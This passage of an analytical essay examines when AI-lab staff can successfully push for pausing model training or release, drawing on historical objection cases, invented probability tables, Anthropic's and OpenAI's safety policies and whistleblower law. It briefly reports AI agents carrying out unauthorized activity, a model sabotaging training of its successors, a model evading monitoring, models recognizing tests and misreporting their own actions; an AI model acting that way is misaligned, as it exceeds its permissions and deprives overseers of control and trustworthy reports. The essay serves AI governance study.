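Anthropic's delay also differed from most of the year's other halts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted it. He delayed one model but rejected the larger demand in principle, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The Business Times notes that the midterm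 elections had made safety legislation more likely, which gave the company another reason to slow down.

### Requests to cancel and requests to change

In six of these cases, the objectors wanted the organization to abandon a project or not to start it. They got their way on biological weapons in 1969, on Dragonfly and, more or less, on Maven. Those at Anthropic got a delay. In eight other cases, the objectors asked for something smaller, and only Stimson and Anthropic's security team succeeded. GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither group, because nobody has published what the objectors asked for.

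This is odd, since smaller requests should be easier to grant. It happens partly because a small request can threaten something large. Synthetic airspeed was one addition to an aircraft, but it put Boeing's promise about training at risk. A declaration against using biological weapons first would have cost no money, but the Joint Chiefs thought it would take away options in a war. Nixon's advisers, by contrast, thought the whole offensive programme had very little value. How much the organization would lose by granting a request seems to matter more than how much of the project would change.

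Maven shows how a request can become easier to grant without changing. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Google's involvement became public in March 2018, employees signed an open letter against it in April, and Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. The signers, who numbered 3,000 or 4,000 depending on the account, had asked Google to cancel. By letting the contract run out, the company could give them most of what they wanted without breaking its agreement with the Pentagon.

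### Which commitments match the outcomes

The stage of the project did not decide these cases. The advisers of October 1949 and the Google staff of January 2021 objected early but did not succeed, while the biological weapons programme and GPT-6.1 Astra did not survive even though both were well advanced.

Past spending is a poor guide to whether a project went ahead. Truman went ahead with both the atomic and hydrogen bombs, although only the atomic bomb had cost much when he made his decisions. Nixon and OpenAI both halted projects after heavy spending.

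The cases are not much more alike in how deadlines were handled. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's launch date despite complaints about rushed testing. A year later, it twice postponed an open-weight model, and it abandoned its October target for GPT-6.1 Astra.

How the organizations responded to objections is partly related to whether they had announced their plans. Google had not announced a launch date for Dragonfly, nor had OpenAI for GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas Boeing had told its customers what to expect from the MAX. But OpenAI shelved erotic conversations with ChatGPT after Altman had publicly promised them, and the American government built a hydrogen bomb even though it had not promised one to anyone when its advisers argued against it.

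Contracts fit the pattern best. Boeing's contract with Southwest and Google's with Israel, both in the table, penalized the company for doing what objectors wanted or for something their objections might lead to, and in both cases the objectors got nothing. Google left Maven when its contract ended, and Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli army, which it was free to do. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, thinks technology workers now succeed less often partly because companies sign contracts that rule out cancellation under staff pressure.

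Two contracts are a small sample, however, and Boeing's managers also cited the cost of synthetic airspeed itself. The absence of a contract also did not help the objectors of 1949 or January 2021.

### Rivals, leaders, access and labour

Fear of losing out to a rival explains the failure of early objections better than any commitment does. Truman worried about a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Google wanted business that another bidder could have taken. But this fear doesn't always prevent a halt, since Anthropic delayed its next model despite close competition.

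A new leader is less likely to stop a programme than the biological weapons case suggests. Truman took over the atomic bomb programme and Johnson the biological weapons programme, and neither president stopped the programme he inherited.

Access to the person in charge did not guarantee success either. The Chicago scientists had very little access in 1945 and lost, but the General Advisory Committee reached Truman in 1949 and also lost. Authority over part of the decision helped more. Stimson ran the War Department, and Laird ran the department that owned the biological weapons. Anthropic's security team could set priorities for other teams, and Google's privacy staff could enforce a company rule against Dragonfly's engineers.

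Most employees have no such authority, but they can refuse to work. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes one such refusal during the dispute over Maven. To compete for secure government contracts, Google needed an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all others. Google asked a group of software engineers to build it, and they refused. Colleagues called them the Group of Nine, and they were influential enough that the company did not want to alienate or work around them. Maven was worth only $9 million, but many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion. Without the air gap, Google would have been at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft.

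Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in October 2018. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) notes that Microsoft employees also asked their company not to bid. Microsoft bid anyway and won, though the Pentagon later cancelled the contract. Both groups objected to the same contract before either company had signed it, so the stage of the project cannot explain the difference. The refusal by Google's engineers might explain it, because it left Google with a weaker bid. The press also contributed to Google's retreat from Maven. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, workers first leaked information about the project to journalists and signed their letter only after the story had appeared.

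*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) attributes some of staff's bargaining power to the shortage of people with AI skills. But scarce skills give staff power only if the organization needs the work they are withholding. Google still needed the air gap, whereas it could dismiss about 50 Nimbus protesters and continue to supply Israel. Staff may therefore lose bargaining power as a project nears completion, because less work remains. Timing would then matter even if managers ignored the money already spent.

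These cases suggest that rivals and the objectors' authority mattered more than how far along the project was. But there is good reason to think these cases are unrepresentative, and others might show the opposite.

### Why the cases cannot give a success rate

This comparison includes only well-documented cases, and people document disasters best. Congressional investigators searched Boeing's records for ignored warnings because two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed. If an engineer at another manufacturer had objected to a similar design at its first review, and the manager had agreed and dropped it, there would have been no crash and no inquiry, and the only record might be a line in the meeting minutes.

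An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that employees make 100 early objections and 100 late ones, and that 30 of each succeed, so timing makes no difference. Suppose also that historians learn of only 10% of the early successes but 50% of the early failures, because some of those projects go wrong later. Late objections are harder to hide, so historians learn of 60% of them, whether they succeed or fail.

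| | Actual successes | Actual failures | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | Success rate in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early objections | 30 | 70 | 3 | 35 | 8% |
| Late objections | 30 | 70 | 18 | 42 | 30% |

Anyone who relied on this record would conclude that late objections are almost four times as likely to succeed.

The distortion depends on how likely successes are to enter the record compared with failures:

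recorded successes ÷ recorded failures = (actual successes ÷ actual failures) × (*s* ÷ *f*)

Here *s* is the share of successes that people record and *f* is the share of failures they record. For late objections *s* and *f* are equal, so the recorded success rate is correct even though 40% of the cases are missing. For early objections *s* is a fifth of *f*, so they would have to succeed about 68% of the time for the recorded success rate to be 30%. Early objectors could therefore have a very large advantage that doesn't appear in the record.

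Even when an early objection is documented as a success, it can be hard to tell whether the objection caused the outcome. In December 2016, after Donald Trump's election, technology workers started a pledge not to help build databases that would identify people by religion or national origin. Boag and colleagues count 2,843 signatures and treat the campaign as successful, because large companies then made similar commitments and the administration did not pursue a registry of Muslims. But nobody had awarded a contract for a registry, and the administration might have dropped the idea anyway.

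There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Early objections may succeed more often because the objectors ask for cheaper changes. Boag and colleagues discuss a similar point that the union organizer Jane McAlevey makes about employers. A vocal minority of janitors could win concessions that cost little, but nurses who want more staff on every ward may have to strike.

Suppose that, at any stage of a project, half of requests for small changes succeed and a tenth of requests to cancel do. If 80 of 100 early objectors ask for small changes and 20 ask to cancel, 42 will succeed. If 20 of 100 late objectors ask for small changes and 80 ask to cancel, only 18 will. Early objections would look more than twice as effective as late ones, even though making a request early doesn't improve its chances.

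This is different from a single change becoming more expensive as work proceeds. Adding a second sensor to a drawing costs less than adding one to a certified aircraft, so someone who asks for it early benefits from the timing. A researcher would have to compare similar requests made at different stages to separate the two effects.

### Data on workers' protests and whistleblowing

Collective Action in Tech, a research and organizing project, keeps the best-known record of protests by technology workers. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan examined the 25 actions in that record that concerned AI and took place between 2010 and 2020, ten of which opposed specific corporate contracts. They divide the handling of a complaint into three steps: someone identifies a harm, the organization decides how to treat it, and the organization responds. These steps can occur at any point in a project. The Microsoft employees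 identified a harm before their company had bid for JEDI, while British Uber drivers went to court in 2020 over dismissals dating back two years.

By design, the archive also leaves out most objections that workers resolved by talking to a manager. It includes an event only if at least two workers were involved, they took the issue outside their own group, and a news publication reported it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan say that managers sometimes acknowledge a harm and deal with it internally, and that workers turn to collective action when the two sides disagree.

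Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions from the same archive by tactic and found that 73 were letters or petitions. Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions at Google and Microsoft and classified the 153 he found by type and motive. About 22% were anonymous leaks, and another 22% were passive internal protests such as petitions. Neither study classified the actions by the stage of the project. Abdalla also asked current and former employees which actions have the most impact, but only five people completed the full exercise, and they gave opinions about tactics, not results from particular projects.

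Abdalla's list and the archive shared only about 40% of their actions. Some of the gap arises because he included individuals and the archive does not, but it suggests that either source alone misses many events that reached the press. Press reports can also exaggerate a request. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers of July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter had urged the government to slow AI development. In the wording quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked only for support in developing the tools to do so.

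Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in *Unlikely Organizers* that workers who took part in protests on social issues were more likely to engage in labour activism at the same company six months to a year later. This helps explain how unions form, but it doesn't show whether the company changed the project.

Research on whistleblowing covers far more people than these cases, but most of them report wrongdoing at work rather than contest a decision about a risky project. In a 2011 American survey, 45% of workers had observed wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it, according to CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012). Nearly half of those who didn't report it cited fear of retaliation. Penn State's *Whistleblower Anonymity and Protection* reproduces figures for 2014 in which tips first exposed 42% of frauds, against 14% for internal audits. These figures don't measure how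 often an objection persuades a manager to stop a lawful project.

The closest data on timing come from a British advice line run by the charity Public Concern at Work. Its advisers ask callers how serious the problem is, whether it is still going on, whom they have told and how those people reacted, according to the charity's *Whistleblowing the inside story*. Vandekerckhove and Phillips used these records to follow people through repeated attempts to raise a concern and to compare how effective different recipients were. This puts each person's attempts in order but doesn't show how far along the project was, since a first attempt may come years into one project and a third attempt may come before another starts.

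None of these datasets appears to record how far a project had advanced when someone objected. Researchers could add this by hand for the ten contract protests in the technology archive, at least where the signing date is public. They would still need a source for objections that managers accepted before anyone protested, such as design review minutes or a company's internal log of safety concerns.

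## When AI laboratory staff could press for a pause

Without data on how often objections succeed at each stage, an employee who wants an AI laboratory to pause has to reason about when to press for it. The timing depends on what the laboratory has already committed, how strong the evidence of danger is, who decides, and what harm a pause could still prevent. All of these change between buying the chips and releasing the model.

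| Decision | Commitments by then | Evidence of danger | Who usually decides | Harm a pause could still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying computing capacity | Few before signing, large contracts afterwards | Forecasts about models that nobody has designed | Top executives | All of it in principle, but the chips could serve many models |
| Approving a training run | Chips and staff | Tests of earlier models, small trial runs | Research and safety leaders | Harm from training, internal use, theft and release |
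| Checkpoint during the run | Part of the cost of training | Tests of the unfinished model, incidents | Research, safety and security leaders | Harm from further training and later stages |
| Internal use | Most of the cost of training | Tests of the trained model | Research and safety leaders | Accidents and sabotage inside the company, harm from release |
| Announcing a date | A trained model that staff already use | Most test results, experience of internal use | Chief executive and product leaders | Harm from release |
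| Release | The same, plus a public promise | Everything except customers' experience | Top executives | Harm from release |

Companies differ most in who decides. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for a model can go ahead. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, so staff could raise a concern with the officer before the company signs one. But the policy's example is a partnership to deploy a model, so the check may not cover chip purchases.

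OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may look at these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Internal use is easy to overlook because the public sees only the release. OpenAI's rules also used to focus on release. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models with "High" capability needed safeguards before deployment, and only "Critical" models also needed them during development. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covered released models but only some internal ones.

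A halt before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier, as the incidents of 2026 showed. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had paused internal deployment of a new model after several incidents and turned the failures into new safety tests. The incidents gave OpenAI better evidence than it had before, but it got that evidence by letting employees use the model. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Anthropic's policy also describes the less visible danger that a model used inside a laboratory could interfere with the training and testing of its successors.

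Once a laboratory has trained a model, someone could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Pausing the release doesn't remove this risk, because the weights stay on the company's computers. Staff who are mainly worried about theft should ask for better security before training begins, or ask the company to delete the model, which is a much larger request than a pause.

### A simple model of timing

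To succeed, an objection has to convince the leaders that the danger is serious, and the leaders then have to be willing to stop. So:

chance of success = chance that the evidence convinces × chance that convinced leaders stop

The first chance usually rises as test results come in, while the second usually falls as commitments build up. These values are invented to show how the two can interact:

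| When staff object | Evidence convinces | Convinced leaders stop | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval of the run | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| At a checkpoint during the run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After the company announces a date | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| After the announcement, with a stopping condition agreed early | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Without a condition, the checkpoint is the best time to object. This agrees with He and Mittal's suggestion that people are least willing to commit more money halfway through, but here it simply follows from the numbers. If better early evidence raised the first chance before approval from 0.2 to 0.4, the early objection would succeed 28% of the time, more often than the one at the checkpoint. The early objection would also be the better choice if a close rival made leaders less willing to interrupt a run, lowering the chance that they stop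 at the checkpoint from 0.5 to 0.2.

The last row assumes that the leaders agreed in advance on what would make them stop. For example, they might have promised not to release a model that misreports its own actions in more than 1% of tests. If the model later exceeds that limit, the objector can point to the leaders' own decision, which might make them more willing to stop even after announcing a release date.

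But leaders may refuse to adopt a condition, or drop it before anyone needs it. Let *q* be the chance that they adopt it and leave it in force. The late objection then succeeds with probability 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.3*q*), or 0.16 + 0.24*q*. This exceeds the 0.25 chance at the checkpoint only if *q* is above 0.375. Asking for a condition is therefore worthwhile even if the company might abandon it, but not if the company almost certainly will. An employee can also ask for a condition at the start and still object at the checkpoint.

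A late halt also prevents less harm, so the chance of success is not enough to compare objections. Suppose that half the expected harm would come from training and internal use, and half from release. A halt before approval would prevent all of it, a halt at the checkpoint perhaps three quarters, and a halt after the announcement only half. Multiplying the chance of success by the share of harm prevented reduces the figure for a late objection with a condition from 0.40 to 0.20, about the same as the 0.19 for an ordinary objection at the checkpoint. A condition that applied at the checkpoint could do better than either. If it raised the leaders' chance of stopping there from 0.5 to 0.7, the result would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.26.

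### Objecting more than once

If the three objections without a condition were independent, someone who made all of them would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. But the same leaders would probably hear all three, and they may take the second less seriously after rejecting the first. Ball feared losing his credibility in this way when he argued against the Vietnam War.

Suppose each rejection halves the chance that the next objection succeeds. The chances at the three stages become 14%, 12.5% and 4%, or 28% overall, which is hardly better than objecting only at the checkpoint. Someone who kept quiet before approval but objected at the checkpoint and again after the announcement would have a 31% chance.

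An employee can still raise a concern before the run without losing much credibility, by making a prediction and asking the company to test it. For example, the employee might predict that by the second checkpoint the model will try to evade its monitoring. If it does, the employee's next warning should be more convincing, and if it doesn't, the employee has a reason to worry less.

### Research on stopping conditions

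Some experimental evidence supports setting conditions in advance. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project is failing. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets and change policy if the project missed them. The other two were to make bad outcomes less threatening and to judge decision-makers on how they reached a decision rather than on its outcome.

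The wording of a condition probably matters too. In a laboratory experiment with 349 information technology professionals, reported in *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal* (Lee, Keil and Kasi, 2012), very specific budget and schedule goals for a software project limited escalation, and so did very difficult ones. A rule that specifies a number or a named test would give leaders less room to decide that a model meets it than a rule that the model must be "safe enough".

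These studies dealt with projects that were failing to meet their own goals, but a safety condition may have to stop a project that is doing well commercially. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at difficult tasks, so an ordinary performance target would not have stopped it.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested two other recommendations in a functioning organization, because most earlier research had used students. They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one. They did not find that reducing the risk of project failure helped. This may count against Simonson and Staw's advice to make bad outcomes less threatening, if the two ideas are similar enough. The 1989 study did not test minimum targets.

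OpenAI moved away from separate responsibility for safety and research in July 2026, when it merged them under one vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger could bring safety staff closer to the decisions. But if the same executive oversees both a model's progress and the review of its dangers, an objector has one fewer independent person to appeal to.

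Someone must also apply the condition, and a formal review does not guarantee that. Many companies use a stage-gate system, in which managers review a new product before it enters each stage of development. *Stage-Gate Escalation*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, is named for the problem of commitment escalating despite these reviews. Reviewers cannot act on bad news they never receive, which may be what happened when Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS. Reviewers can also let a project through on the understanding that the team will fix the problem at the next stage, when stopping will cost more.

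### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had the best-known condition of this kind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Under that version, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organization.

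Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its new policy, Anthropic promised delays in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For AI research, that means a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to having one, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures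 match theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation that worries many employees most, in which a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. The promise about having a clear lead may seldom apply at all, because the leading American companies are so close together. Where neither promise applies, Anthropic can continue, although its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report if its argument depends heavily on the risks that other companies already create. Staff could try to influence that approval if they know about it in time.

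The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety pledges worthless. In the model, this second view means *q* is close to zero. That goes too far, because breaking a pledge can embarrass a company even when the pledge cannot force it to stop. But Anthropic's decision shows that a company can remove a condition under competitive pressure, which is when staff would need it.

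Removing the pledge did not prevent Anthropic from pausing parts of its work later in 2026, but it may have made it harder for some objections to succeed. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to a choice of at least two recipients, and the board receives quarterly updates on the reports. Under the old policy, an employee could have reported continued training without the required safeguards as a breach. Since February, the same decision might comply with the policy, so the employee would have to argue that it was unwise. Google's privacy staff had an easier argument against Dragonfly because its engineers had broken an existing rule.

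Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May 2026. Employees who plan to rely on a particular promise should check that the current version still contains it.

### OpenAI's safety cases

Like OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries with serious safety risks have long used them.

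On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using this approach before deployment. It said that laboratories should not continue any frontier RL run without structured safety documentation. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

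If OpenAI applies the proposal strictly, the proposal would most help early objectors, who are easy to ignore under ordinary rules because they have little evidence of danger. A safety case requires the project's supporters to show that it is safe, so a lack of evidence either way is a reason to wait. To argue for a pause, an employee would only need to find a serious gap in the supporters' argument.

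How serious a gap in a safety case must be to justify pressing for a pause depends on the standard of proof. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases and said that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but that a good case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying a system would cause a catastrophe. Leaders could compare that limit with a maximum they had agreed beforehand, but without one they could accept whatever figure the safety case produced.

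OpenAI's guidelines include some more specific conditions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognize that they are being tested, set thresholds that would block further progress, keep tamper-proof records of the models' actions, and have an alert system that automatically pauses a run. An automatic pause removes the need to persuade anyone at the moment of danger, although someone still has to decide when to restart.

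In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists the guidelines' operational measures, which include a place for dissents through "pre-mortems", exercises in which people imagine that a project has gone wrong and ask why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve runs. Thezvi would also like the board and ordinary technical staff to be able to block a run, so that the power to refuse does not rest with one level of management. Recording a dissent is much weaker than blocking a run, but it gives staff a set occasion to object and makes it harder for the approvers to claim later that nobody warned them.

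The guidelines cover only RL training. By that stage the company has already paid for pretraining, so the safety case comes at what would count as a checkpoint in the model above. An employee who wanted to stop the whole project would still need to object earlier. In November, OpenAI described separate safety reviews for the move to internal use and then to release. In the same statement, it said it had already introduced safety cases, but it did not say that a weak case would always stop a run.

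Outside assessors could make the reviews harder to ignore. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations to examine models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and training checkpoints, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An employee could discuss a problem with these assessors, but Apollo can publish what it learns that way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

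### Weak evidence, rivals and decisions nobody announces

Waiting for better evidence makes sense when an early alarm is little more than a guess, but staff can sometimes get that evidence before the large run starts. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. An employee who thinks a proposed run is dangerous could ask for the same thing. A pause is less disruptive than a cancellation, and the smaller runs might produce the evidence needed to justify cancelling. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in larger or more capable models, so a reassuring small run would not prove that the large one was safe.

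Competition is harder to deal with, because even leaders who believe an objector may fear a less careful rival, as Anthropic's new policy shows. The best answer would be a rule that applies to every company, since leaders who believed the objector would then have less reason to continue. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

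Until then, staff could ask for restraint that depends on what rivals do. In September thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. He thought Anthropic should not announce this, because a public commitment might raise problems under antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Outsiders would find an unannounced commitment hard to check, but employees would know about it and could object if the company broke it.

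Staff may also not know that a decision is coming. Anthropic's policy gives regular staff the final, unredacted versions of its risk reports, which are more useful than the public ones. But the company produces these reports every three to six months, not for every release. When it starts using a model internally that could pose significant new risks, it must publish a discussion of those risks within 30 days of recognizing this. Employees may have been using the model for weeks by then. These documents help staff judge the company's reasoning, but they often arrive too late to influence the decision.

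David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in autumn 2026 and said that its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blames the culture more than any missing rule. If he is right, even a good condition could fail because nobody has time to check it properly. Staff could ask for a schedule of upcoming decisions and a minimum testing period before each one. The best time to ask would be before the company sets a launch date.

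### Legal protection

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation for reporting violations of the law. That was a problem for the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn about advanced AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

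Before a training run begins, the company has probably done nothing unlawful, so an employee who objects has only a forecast to report. Employees may therefore have the least protection when the company has committed least to the project.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the state's AI safety law narrowed who qualifies for the whistleblower protection it promised and weakened the safeguards, so staff there may not be covered. In Utah, a bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

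A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation or a security weakness. A violation would include a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, so the danger would not have to be illegal. But because the danger must be specific, the bill might better protect someone who reports a failed test than someone with a general worry about the next model. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, although Grassley had tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. If it passes, it will protect objectors from retaliation but will not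 require the company to pause.

Employment agreements can also keep people quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic's policy rules out agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

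Retaliation is difficult to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to its planned erotic chat feature. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. OpenAI shelved the feature two months later, so even if her objection contributed to that decision, she was no longer there to benefit from it.

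In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped lead its safety-case programme. The three wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that they had followed the company's norms and that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization (thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

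The public evidence does not show who is right. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now hesitate to discuss an urgent problem with outside experts if they are unsure what they can share. The three researchers asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with such organizations. Employees would be wise to get an answer before they need it, because a test result that justifies a pause may leave them only days to act.
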